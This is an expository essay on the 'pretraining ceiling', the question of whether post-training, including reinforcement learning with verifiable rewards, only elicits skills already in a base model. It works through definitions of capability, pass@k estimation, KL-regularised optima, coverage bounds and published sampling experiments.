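# Operational definitions of a pretraining ceiling on language model capability

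## What it means to say a skill is already in a base model

The pretraining ceiling is a proposed limit on what a large language model can do. Under this proposal, a model acquires its skills during pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict text, and all later training can only bring those skills out. If this is true, a developer who examined a model thoroughly enough after pretraining would know everything the finished product could do. Otherwise, later training can add skills that no such examination would find.

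Researchers disagree about whether a skill is already in a base model partly because they define this differently. Some require only that the model give the right answer a probability above zero. Others require one success in a given number of attempts, success under a good prompt, or success after a little training. Still others count the bits needed to describe the change that training makes, or look for the skill in the model's internal activations. Most of the experiments use open models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, so it is an assumption that their results also hold for the largest commercial systems.

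### From predicting text to reinforcement learning

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are chunks of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). Repeating this step produces a whole answer. In pretraining, an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the tokens that come next in a vast collection of text become more probable. The model at the end of this stage is called a base model.

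A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. For example, a small base model given "347 × 286 =" may print 99,242, which is correct. It may also print a wrong number, or another exercise, because worksheets often list exercises one after another. There are 810,000 problems that multiply two three-digit numbers, so remembering a handful of them could not explain a high score.

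At each step the network computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ),

where τ is the temperature. A low temperature favours the leading tokens. If only two tokens are in play, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at τ = 1, then at τ = 0.6 they have about 0.91 and 0.09, and as τ approaches zero the model always prints the leader. The program that runs the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of five tokens, each with an even chance, comes out about 3% of the time.

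Post-training is any training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good answers, and the optimiser makes those answers more probable. Distillation usually works the same way, except that another model, the teacher, writes the answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, an automatic verifier gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and the optimiser makes the rewarded answers more probable. Nobody has to supply worked solutions, and for multiplication the verifier can be a pocket calculator.

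### Where the ceiling claim came from

OpenAI gave an early version in January 2022, when it announced InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model that it had trained further on human comparisons of answers. The company suggested that this training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out with prompts alone. It reasoned that the training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, too little to teach the model much that was new. This is weak evidence at best, because a small share of an enormous training run can still be a lot of training, and some skills may not need much.

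In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which later writers quote: a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment merely "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". By alignment they mean the training that fits a model to its tasks and users. They inferred that a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model, and supported this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples. The ceiling claim is stronger than their hypothesis because it says "entirely" rather than "almost entirely".

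A forum essay, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, calls the hypothesis's phrasing vague and attacks its corollary instead, arguing that if the corollary is false, so is the hypothesis, whatever its exact meaning. This argument works only if the corollary follows from the hypothesis. A model could have learnt a skill in pretraining and still need a hundred thousand examples to show it reliably. Conversely, a thousand examples might be enough to teach a model something small and new.

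In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert favours the view that post-training elicits what a model already has. Yet he calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong, because post-training raises scores on reasoning tests and so does far more than set a style. These positions are compatible, since skills can come from pretraining even if later training changes more than format. Lambert also reports the main counterargument to elicitation, that post-training teaches specific skills. Its supporters can point to the very large fine-tuning datasets behind early open models.

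Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that much of this dispute comes from missing definitions. Supporters have variously pointed out that adaptation needs few examples, that it changes few parameters, and that prompts can work without changing any parameters. Critics have assumed that a model with the relevant knowledge should reach its best score very easily, and have shown that models often do not. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given score.

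The claim returned in 2025 in a dispute over RLVR, which many people credited with teaching models new ways to reason. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used repeated sampling to compare models before and after RLVR, and concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". Their ceiling is narrower than the one in *LIMA* because it applies only to RLVR as developers then practised it. They found that distillation can bring in new reasoning patterns from a teacher model. Some of the models they started with were also not base models in the strict sense. For mathematics they used pretrained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, but for code they used one instruction-tuned model and one distilled model.

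There is some mathematics behind the suspicion that reinforcement learning cannot reach far. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, consider training that rewards good answers but charges a price for moving away from the base model. It maximises

E[R(x, y)] − β KL(q ‖ p₀),

where R is the reward for answer y to prompt x, p₀ is the base model's distribution over answers, q is the trained model's, the KL term measures how far q has moved from p₀, and β sets the price. The distribution that does best is

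q*(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y) / β).

Training of this kind multiplies the probabilities that the base model already assigns. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.2, the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. This raises a success rate of 4% to 86%, which would look like a new skill on any benchmark, but it raises a success rate of one in a billion only to about one in seven million, which would go unnoticed.

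The formula describes an ideal endpoint with a fixed reference model and a fixed penalty. Some training recipes omit the penalty, and some add search or tools that find answers the base model would almost never write. Li and Liu therefore ask whether training made behaviours that were already within practical reach more likely, or brought new ones within reach. They do not equate supervised fine-tuning with elicitation or reinforcement learning with creation.

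### One form for all the versions

"Within practical reach" and its alternatives still need definitions, and it helps to write them all in the same form. A model has the skill for task *T* at score *d*, under access method *A* and budget *B*, if applying *A* within budget *B* yields a score of at least *d* on *T*.

In the running example *T* is the set of all three-digit multiplication problems, equally likely, with one point for each correct product, and *d* might be 90%. The access method is whatever someone does to get the skill out of the model. It could be drawing a single answer, drawing many and letting a verifier pick out a correct one, adding worked examples to the prompt, or training briefly. The budget caps the samples, the prompt length or the training examples. The ceiling claim then reads:

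*If the post-trained model reaches d on T, the base model has T under (A, B, d).*

One task on which the trained model reaches *d* and the base model falls short, under the stated *A* and *B*, refutes it.

Suppose our small base model gets each problem right 4% of the time, and RLVR raises this to 90%. If *A* is a single answer, the base model lacks three-digit multiplication at *d* = 90%. If *A* is a hundred answers and a calculator to check them, the chance of at least one success on a problem is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98%, which is above *d*, so the base model has the skill. Both statements are true, and two people who each defend one of them have chosen different values of *A* but don't disagree about the model.

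Published thresholds differ enough to change whether a model counts as having a skill. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's capability if the chance of success in one attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) puts a task in the "null set", meaning that success is negligible, if that chance is below about 0.023. It uses this figure because a model that fails all 128 attempts at a task could still have a true success rate as high as roughly 3/128, at 95% confidence. A multiplication problem that a model solves 1.5% of the time is therefore within its capability under the first definition but in the null set under the second.

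The access method need not involve the model's answers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts the usual practice of inferring capabilities from task performance with a definition based on internal computation. Under that definition, a model can add if any circuit inside it performs addition, even if the circuit is never active, so a model that gets every sum wrong could still count as able to add.

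### Two ways to empty the claim, and four tests

A researcher can easily choose *A* and *B* so that the ceiling claim cannot fail, for example by using a definition under which every model has every skill. Yue and colleagues concede that even choosing tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct line of reasoning given an astronomical number of samples, but they reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 samples. Other access methods have the same weakness, since a prompt can contain the answers and a network with random weights can learn to multiply with enough training.

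The other way is circular. Suppose someone argues that the base model already had the skill of multiplication because RLVR brought it to 90%, and such training only brings out what is there. On this reasoning, "the base model has *T*" means no more than "training got the model to do *T*", so the ceiling claim is true by definition, whatever training produces. OpenAI's argument from the 2% figure is weak, but it isn't circular, because one can measure the share of compute without knowing which skills emerged.

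A definition that keeps the claim open to refutation should pass four tests:

1. It gives the verdict "absent" on negative controls, that is, on models known to lack the skill, such as a network with random weights.
2. An evaluator can apply it to the base model before any post-training has taken place.
3. The evaluator fixes the budget in advance, and does not raise it until the skill appears.
4. It separates hidden skills from taught ones.

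The choice of budget is hard to justify. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to pick a single pair of program length and score that would count as superficial, so they report the whole trade-off curve between the two. That is a sensible way to present the data, but anyone who asserts or denies the ceiling claim has to choose a point on the curve.

Separating hidden skills from taught ones is even harder, and random weights don't help. Suppose two base models both score near zero on three-digit multiplication. The first learnt to multiply in pretraining but rarely does so when asked. The second never learnt to multiply, but it can recall times tables and add long columns, and 200 worked examples are enough for it to learn to combine these skills. A definition that counts a skill as present whenever 200 examples are enough to produce it would count multiplication as present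 in both models, even though the second learnt it from the examples.

### Harding and Sharadin's account of capability

According to one philosophical tradition, to say that you can swim is to say that you would swim if you tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this idea to machine learning. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts their definition and summarises it this way: a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

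The conditional is needed because competence, the underlying capacity, can differ from performance, which is how that capacity shows on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a child may fail a test of whether she understands false beliefs because the wording confuses her, and that a base model may fail the same test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it gives to the possible completions show the competence. Correct answers can also mislead, since a model can get 347 × 286 right without multiplying if it has memorised the answer or is prompted to print 99,242 whatever the question.

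Harding and Sharadin's definition deals with both problems. A model has a capability if, under some background conditions (a prompt, a sampling procedure and so on), it reliably succeeds on test questions when it tries. A model "tries" when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, which implies no will or intention. Their behavioural test for trying is whether the output changes when, and only when, the input changes in a way that matters to the task. A model that is trying to multiply should change its answer if 347 becomes 348, but not if "×" becomes "times". The evaluator discards the answers that fail this test and scores the rest.

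This definition splits a success rate into two factors, how often the model tries and how often it succeeds when it tries. Our base model's 4% could mean that it tries 5% of the time and succeeds in 80% of those attempts, or that it tries 80% of the time and succeeds in 5% of them. In the first case, RLVR could raise the score to about 90% mostly by making the model try nearly every time, as a defender of the ceiling claim would expect. In the second, RLVR would have to raise the success rate among attempts from 5% to at least 90%. The ceiling claim would then be false under this definition, unless some other prompt had already achieved that rate with the base model. Harding and Sharadin think that reinforcement learning from human feedback mostly changes how often a model tries. That is plausible for refusals of harmful requests, their main example, but it doesn't show what RLVR does to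 arithmetic.

Judged by the four tests, the account has an advantage over the circular definition because an evaluator can apply it before post-training. It handles negative controls less well. A network with random weights never tries to multiply, so the statement that it succeeds whenever it tries is vacuously true. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, and fixing a minimum number of attempts beforehand would turn that advice into a rule. The lack of a search budget is a more serious problem. The definition requires only that suitable conditions exist and does not limit the search for them, so failure with a thousand prompts does not conclusively show that the skill is absent.

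It is also still hard to distinguish a skill the model already had from one that the prompt or fine-tuning taught it. The condition about trying rules out a prompt that gives the answer to a multiplication problem, but perhaps not one that explains long multiplication step by step to a model that had never learnt it. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a different model, and take success after very little fine-tuning as indirect evidence about the original. They don't specify how little fine-tuning that must be.

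Wolfgang Schwarz also raises a philosophical objection to all conditional accounts. He describes two people who can each do something that in fact amounts to saving some miners, though neither has saving them as an option. On a conditional analysis, only one of them can save the miners, and Schwarz sees no useful sense of "can" in which that is true. He thinks that more sophisticated versions, which require a high rate of success across possible situations, have the same problem. His distinction between having an option and being able to do something that amounts to it also applies to base models. Any base model can print the digits 99,242, which amounts to giving the product of 347 and 286, but it does not follow that the model can multiply.

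## Why nonzero probability makes the ceiling claim trivially true

The weakest definition of having a skill requires only that the base model assign a correct answer a probability above zero. The access method is then sampling with an unlimited budget. Practically every language model meets this definition for every task, so the ceiling claim is true whatever post-training does.

The softmax, the formula that turns a network's scores into probabilities, gives every token a positive probability at every step. Its numerator, exp(z_i / τ), is positive for any finite score z_i, and its denominator is a sum of finitely many such terms, so it is positive and finite. The probability of a whole string is a product of finitely many token probabilities, so it is positive too. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) draw the same conclusion in *The Invisible Leash?* for every finite answer that the generation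 rules permit.

A proof's probability is nonzero regardless of what the network has learnt. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives positive probability to every proof that fits in its 1,024-token context window, including proofs of theorems that nobody has proved yet. A network with random weights does too, so the definition fails the test on negative controls.

These probabilities can be extremely small. If an untrained model assigns equal probability to each of the 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, the probability that it produces one specified answer of 200 tokens, about a paragraph, is (1/150,000)²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰³⁵. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had sampled a billion answers a second since the Big Bang, the total would still be fewer than 10¹⁰⁷ answers.

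In practice, 32-bit arithmetic rounds positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero, so a very unlikely token may end up with a probability of exactly zero. But it would be odd if the limits of a model's skills depended on its number format.

### Truncated decoding

Many programs that run language models don't sample from the full softmax. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep. This makes some strings impossible, so a capability can count as "absent" under the definition.

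Unfortunately, the verdict now depends on a decoder setting, even when the model's weights stay the same. Take the first section's pair of tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and suppose that only the second leads to the correct product. With p = 0.9, the program keeps both tokens because the first one's probability is below 0.9. At a temperature of 0.6, that probability rises above 0.9, so the program discards the second token and the correct product becomes impossible.

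Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, is the extreme case. Each prompt then has only one possible answer, so the ceiling claim is false if RLVR corrects even one mistake, whereas no improvement can refute the claim under the full softmax. Anyone who uses this definition therefore has to state the decoder settings, and even then it doesn't answer the interesting question of how hard it is to get the answer out.

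### Why reinforcement learning cannot leave the support

A model's support is the set of outputs to which it gives nonzero probability. One defence of the ceiling claim is that reinforcement learning cannot give probability to outputs outside the base model's support. For training with a KL penalty, this is a theorem that follows from the formula for the best distribution, which the first section gave without proof.

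Fix a prompt, and write the quantity that training maximises as

J(q) = Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p₀(y)).

Now define

q*(y) = p₀(y) exp(R(y) / β) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(y) exp(R(y) / β).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β log(q*(y) / p₀(y)) + β log Z. If we put this into J, the terms in p₀ cancel and leave

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q*).

The first term doesn't depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the unique optimum. Wu and colleagues use this argument for rewards of 0 and 1. Li and Liu reach the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for optimising under a constraint.

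Since exp(R(y) / β) is positive and finite, q* is zero exactly where p₀ is zero. Any distribution that gave positive probability to an answer outside the base model's support would incur an infinite penalty. The theorem is therefore valid, but it excludes no finite answer, because the softmax gives every finite string positive probability. It would still hold if training turned a network with random weights into a first-rate mathematician, and no benchmark score could contradict it.

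The formula doesn't even imply that the gains from training are modest. Suppose that just one 200-token answer earns a reward of 1, and that training starts from the earlier model, which assigns all tokens equal probability. If β is 0.0004, the optimum multiplies the odds of that answer by e²⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁸⁶, which raises them from 10⁻¹⁰³⁵ to about 10⁵⁰. A model at this optimum gives the right answer practically every time. But a training run that learns only from sampled answers would never reach the optimum, because it would have to sample the right answer before it could reward it. The support theorem has no implications for whether training finds that answer.

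With rewards of 0 and 1, the ideal formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor, which is never less than one. Wu and colleagues infer that the chance of at least one success in k attempts cannot fall, for any k. But real training departs from the ideal here too. In their experiments, RLVR models no longer solved some problems that their starting models had solved.

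### Some prompt will produce the answer

Unlimited prompting similarly makes the claim trivial, because a prompt can contain the answer. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) treats prompting as a problem in control theory, the study of how to steer a system through its inputs. According to the paper, a well-trained model can reach any meaningful sentence with nonzero probability. Whether a user can steer it to a particular meaning becomes a non-trivial question only when time and prompt length are limited, and the paper suggests a prompt engineer's working day as the time limit.

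*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) defines controllability using a limit on prompt length. A model is k-ε controllable on a set of test cases if prompts of at most k tokens can produce the desired output in all but a fraction ε of the cases. The definition excludes outputs that the user's input supplies in place of the model.

They tested three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on snippets of Wikipedia text, 8 to 32 tokens long. For each snippet, an algorithm searched for up to ten tokens to place in front that would make a chosen target the model's most likely next token. It succeeded more than 97% of the time when the target was the token that came next in the Wikipedia text, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens that the model ranked highest. When they drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, the success rate for one model, Falcon-7b, was 46.43%.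 Still, four or fewer added tokens were sometimes enough to turn one of the least likely tokens into the most likely one.

These rates are lower bounds, since the search can miss a prompt that works. Showing that no prompt works requires a proof. Bhargava and colleagues proved that when the size of the inputs to a single self-attention layer is capped, there are some outputs that no prompt of k tokens can produce. A self-attention layer is the component that passes information between positions in the text. This limit loosens in proportion to k, and the proof doesn't cover a whole model.

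The experiments also concern single tokens, and making a model output a particular token does not show that it has a skill. A prompt tailored to one question can encode the answer. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so ten of them can hold 160 bits, while a six-digit product takes about 20. If the evaluator must instead choose one ten-token prompt before seeing any of the questions, the prompt cannot list all 810,000 products. If that prompt still raises the score to 90% across all the problems, the model must be doing much of the multiplication itself.

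Users working under limits also can't always find a suitable prompt. *GenCtrl* (2026) gives a method for estimating which outputs a user can reach in a dialogue, with statistical bounds on the error. In its tests, current language and image models were "seldom controllable on simple tasks". The assumption that some prompt would work is therefore safe only if there are no limits on the prompt or the search.

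### A threshold instead of zero

The obvious repair is to require more than a nonzero probability. Wu and colleagues define s(x) as the chance that one sampled answer to problem x passes the verifier, under a stated decoding protocol that includes the temperature and any truncation. The accessible set at threshold ε contains the problems for which

s(x) > ε.

The definition adds up the probabilities of all correct answers to a problem. This matters because a long worked solution can have thousands of acceptable wordings, and a model can produce a correct one a third of the time even though each wording has a tiny probability.

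Unlike a claim about support, a claim about the accessible set can be false. If a model fails a problem in all n independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on s(x) is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After 8,192 failures, the limit is about 0.00037. With ε = 0.001, an evaluator needs 2,995 failures in a row to place the problem outside the set at that confidence level. If the trained model then solves the problem one time in ten, that result refutes the ceiling claim at that threshold.

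Even pure reweighting can give a model a skill it lacked. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts, and training with β = 0.2 reaches its ideal optimum. The odds of success grow by a factor of 148, which raises the success rate to about 7%. With a threshold of ε = 0.001, the base model lacks the skill and the trained model has it, although training only multiplied probabilities that were already there. So "training only reweights the base model" can be true when "the base model already had the skill" is false.

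Li and Liu call strict support "too weak for capability analysis" and replace it with accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can produce under finite budgets. They describe it as a landscape. Behaviours in *basins* appear reliably under ordinary sampling. Behaviours in *tails* are rare in single attempts but appear when someone draws many answers. Behaviours behind *barriers* depend on a chain of improbable intermediate steps, on long-term planning or on tools. Behaviours in the *unsupported* region have zero probability under the base model. Li and Liu count training that amplifies basins or tails as elicitation.

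Their account explains why elicitation can look sudden. A rare answer overtakes a common one when its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the ratio between their original probabilities. If a wrong product starts out 10,000 times as likely as the right one, and the right one earns 1 more unit of reward, the right one overtakes it when β falls below about 0.11. A benchmark score can jump at that point even if the model already gave the right product a small probability.

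The line between tails and barriers is less clear, since a behaviour behind a barrier also has a small positive probability. Multiplying two fifty-digit numbers by hand takes 2,500 one-digit products. A model that gets each of them right 99% of the time, independently, gets them all right about once in 80 billion attempts. If a checker sees only the final answers, this is a very long tail. But if the checker examines each one-digit product and makes the model redo the wrong ones, the model needs only a little over 2,500 products. Whether a behaviour is in a tail or behind a barrier therefore depends partly on the access method.

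Li and Liu define the unsupported region by a probability of zero, which an untruncated softmax never assigns. The region makes sense only as a limiting case, for behaviours so improbable that no budget under consideration would reveal them. Li and Liu accept that accessible support depends on the model, decoder, evaluation signal and budget, and say that it has no unique estimator. So their four regions are useful for describing a dispute, but nobody can use them to settle one without supplying the numbers.

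### What low coverage costs

Theorists have studied the same quantity under the name of coverage, which is roughly how much probability a model gives to good answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, compare the base model p₀ with some other distribution π. For testing a skill, π would be one that performs the task well. Their coverage profile is

Cov_N = Pr[π(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ≥ N],

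where x is a random problem and y an answer drawn from π. It measures how often the base model gives a good answer no more than 1/N of the probability that π gives it. Despite the name, it counts what the base model fails to cover, so small values are good.

Suppose π always prints the correct product in one fixed format, and the base model gives that string a probability above 1% on 90% of problems. Then Cov₁₀₀ is 10%. Chen and colleagues prove that if Cov_M is at most one half, best-of-n sampling with n ≥ 2M log(1/δ) has an average reward at most Cov_M + δ below π's. With M = 100 and δ = 0.01, drawing 922 answers and submitting one that passes the verifier gives a score of at least 89%.

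They also prove a converse. For any base model, any π and any n of at least two, there is a reward for which best-of-n falls short of π by at least half of Cov_2n. The proof uses a reward given only to answers that the base model is at least 2n times less likely to produce than π is. The base model's chance of producing such an answer in n draws is at most half of π's chance in one draw. This is a worst-case result, and on a real task the base model may rarely produce π's most likely solution but still find another that is just as good.

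Pretraining loss is only loosely connected to coverage. Chen and colleagues show that about exp(KL/δ) samples are enough to come within δ of the best reward, where KL is the divergence of the model from its training data, provided that those data contain good answers often enough. A divergence of 5 and a tolerance of 0.1 give e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹ samples, and the divergence generally grows with the length of the answer. Coverage can be much better than this bound suggests. When they trained transformers to find paths through graphs, the divergence grew with the length of the path, but coverage at the end of training did not get worse. In another of their graph experiments, coverage deteriorated at times during training while the divergence kept falling, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee that more skills are within reach.

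These results concern best-of-n, and Chen and colleagues say that the need for coverage in reinforcement learning is less well understood. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) addresses that case. Its coverage coefficient is the largest ratio q*(y|x) / p₀(y|x) over all problems and answers, where q* is the KL-regularised optimum. Informally, this is the number of answers one must draw from the base model to get a good one by chance.

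This number depends heavily on the penalty β. For a problem that the base model solves once in a billion attempts, β = 0.2 gives a coefficient of only about 148, but the gain from training would then be too small to notice, as the first section showed. With β = 0.04, the optimal policy succeeds about 99% of the time, and the coefficient is close to a billion.

Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner that can use the model only by sampling from it must either ask for rewards on at least an eighth of all possible answers or draw a number of samples that grows with the coverage coefficient. This growth stops at caps that depend on the penalty and the number of trainable parameters. They construct a problem with one good answer hidden among many bad ones. The learner can draw from the base model until the answer appears, or it can search blindly through the parameters,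 which takes time exponential in their number.

Low coverage increases the computation needed but not necessarily the amount of feedback. An earlier algorithm needs only a modest number of rewards whatever the coverage, although nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Foster and colleagues give a new one that also needs few rewards and runs in time polynomial in the coverage coefficient. Under a further assumption about the form of the optimum, a method that explores step by step depends only on the coverage of single tokens. That fits the example of the fifty-digit numbers, where checking each step reduced 80 billion attempts to a few thousand steps.

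The theorems apply to a simplified class of models, roughly those in which training adjusts only the last layer. The lower bound shows that hard cases exist, not that every skill with low coverage is hard to teach. A real network might get better at three-digit products by practising on two-digit ones. Even so, unlike the support theorem, these results quantify how much harder low probability can make training. Chen and colleagues' measure is difficult to use as a test, however, because it requires the probabilities under π. These are generally unknown when π is the distribution of the training data, except in distillation from a teacher whose probabilities are available. An evaluator will usually have to count successes instead.

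### Whose budget sets the threshold

All these repairs are open to the objection that any threshold is arbitrary. As the first section showed, a model can have a skill under one published threshold and lack it under another, and nothing about the model gives a reason to prefer either threshold.

A defender of thresholds can reply that a budget is a fact about the person using the model. Suppose an answer costs a hundredth of a cent, so a student with $10 can draw 100,000 answers and a company with $1 million can draw 10 billion. If the model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the student will probably get no solutions and the company will get thousands. If both have a verifier to identify correct answers, it is not arbitrary to say that the skill is available to the company but not to the student.

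This reply works well when the question is what a particular actor could do with a model. It means a skill can become available because sampling gets cheaper, with no change in the weights, which is odd but harmless as long as the claim states the budget. The reply is less helpful when the question is whether RLVR taught the model something, because that doesn't depend on how much sampling someone can afford. It is better then to use the training run's own budget. If the run drew 2,000 answers to a problem that the base model solves less than once in a million attempts, it very probably had no correct answer to reinforce at the outset. Any later success must owe something to what the model learnt during training, perhaps from easier problems. In many cases the exact cutoff doesn't matter, because almost any budget is enough for a success rate of 4% and no budget is enough for one of 10⁻¹⁰³⁵.

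A forum argument gives a reason unrelated to budgets to stop counting successes at some point, based on the difference between a network and the algorithm it has learnt. A network that has learnt to act as a calculator gives some tiny probability to printing "Tuesday" after "347 × 286 =", but the calculator algorithm would never produce that word. If chance forces the word out, the network is no longer running the algorithm. Similarly, one could force a present-day model, token by token, to recite a proof from the distant future, but its internal activity would not amount to thinking the proof through. As k grows, the extra successes at first come from unusual but genuine runs of the learnt algorithm, but at astronomically large k they are accidents, and the model is behaving much like a random network.

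The distinction is plausible, and it explains what is wrong with crediting GPT-2 with every proof. It also makes the ceiling claim substantive, because the claim becomes that reinforcement learning can adjust the learned algorithm but cannot replace it. But the argument doesn't establish the k at which successes stop being genuine and become accidental. Counting successes can't establish it either, because a correct product looks the same whether the model computed it or sampled it by chance. Another participant in the discussion objected that each round of training changes what the model samples in the next, so a long run could gradually move from outputs the learned algorithm was likely to produce to outputs that were merely possible for the network.

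## Comparing base and trained models by repeated sampling

To apply a threshold, researchers sample many answers from a base model and its trained version, and count the problems that each solves at least once. Much of the dispute over RLVR depends on these counts. They measure accessible support directly, but the conclusion varies greatly with the number of attempts and the choice of base model.

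### Pass@k and its estimator

If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@k is the average of this chance over all the problems in a benchmark. The table shows how the chance grows with k for a problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts and for one that it solves once in a million.

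| k | p = 0.001 | p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 128 | 12.0% | 0.013% |
| 1,024 | 64.1% | 0.10% |

An evaluator doesn't know p and has to work from n sampled answers, of which c are correct. Putting c/n into the formula gives a result that is too low on average. Yue and colleagues instead use an unbiased estimator that Mark Chen and others published in 2021 in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. For each problem it is

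1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k answers, chosen from the n, that contain no correct answer. Each batch is as good as a fresh draw of k answers, so the estimate is right on average. If 2 answers out of 1,024 are correct, the estimator puts the chance of success in 128 attempts at 23.4%, while the simple formula gives 22.1%.

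When k equals n, the samples form only one batch, so the estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, which makes the curve noisiest at its right-hand end, where the comparison matters most. AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, is especially sensitive to this noise because a single lucky success moves the curve by 3.3 percentage points.

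Pass@k credits a correct answer even if nobody could have picked it out of the batch. Yue and colleagues accept this because they want to measure a model's limits rather than its practical value.

### What a run of failures shows

As the last section showed, if a model fails all 8,192 attempts at a problem, its success rate p on that problem is below about 0.00037 at 95% confidence. No number of failures can show that p is zero. A model with a success rate of one in 10,000 fails all 8,192 attempts 44% of the time, and a model with a rate of one in a million nearly always does. The bound also applies to only one problem at a time. For a bound that holds for all of 100 unsolved problems at once with 95% confidence, an evaluator has to raise it to about 0.00093.

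Refuting the ceiling claim on a problem therefore requires the base model to fail a long run of attempts and the trained model to succeed at a rate clearly above the upper bound those failures place on the base model's success rate. No successes in 8,192 attempts before training and 30 in 100 afterwards would be convincing evidence. If the trained model succeeded only once in 8,192 attempts, the difference could be due to chance.

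Repeated sampling does fairly well on the four tests from the first section. An evaluator can run it before any post-training, with a budget fixed in advance. A network with random weights fails any problem whose answer is hard to guess. Sampling doesn't change the weights, so it cannot teach the model anything. Repeated sampling can still miss a skill that the model has but doesn't show with the prompt used.

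A comparison can give the base model k attempts and the trained model one, or give both models k attempts. The first version tests whether training supplied a skill that a user now gets in a single answer, and the second tests whether training extended the set of problems the model can solve at all. The ceiling claim is easier to defend in the first version, because the trained model can exceed the limit only by doing better in one attempt than the base model does in the best of its k attempts.

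### Yue and colleagues' comparison

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared each of five base models with a version that another group had trained by RLVR. The base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that rewarded only correct final answers. The tests ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024. For code and for problems with images, the starting models had already had some post-training.

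Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could generate up to 16,384 tokens. The temperature was 0.6 and top-p was 0.95, so the results describe a truncated distribution rather than the full softmax.

The trained models usually solved more problems when given one attempt at each. As the number of attempts per problem, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, which has 272 quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points, or around 24 problems, at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models with especially strong results on AIME 2024, began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but also ended up behind. The curves were similar for code and visual problems. Hand checks of some hard problems suggested that most of the base models' successes were not lucky guesses.

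Curves like these can cross when training makes most problems much easier but leaves the model unable to solve the rest. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves 80 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 20. Training raises pass@1 from 5% to 72%. But the base model is ahead at k = 32, and by k = 128 it solves nearly all the problems, while the trained model stays at 80%.

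Yue and colleagues saw something like this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves. They trained it on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and held back another 821 for testing. After 450 steps of GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, pass@1 on the test problems had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 had fallen from 69.1% to 63.9%. Drawing more answers per problem during training helped a little at large k. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, although the ideal formula from the last section implies that such training cannot lower pass@k. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's did not close the gap.

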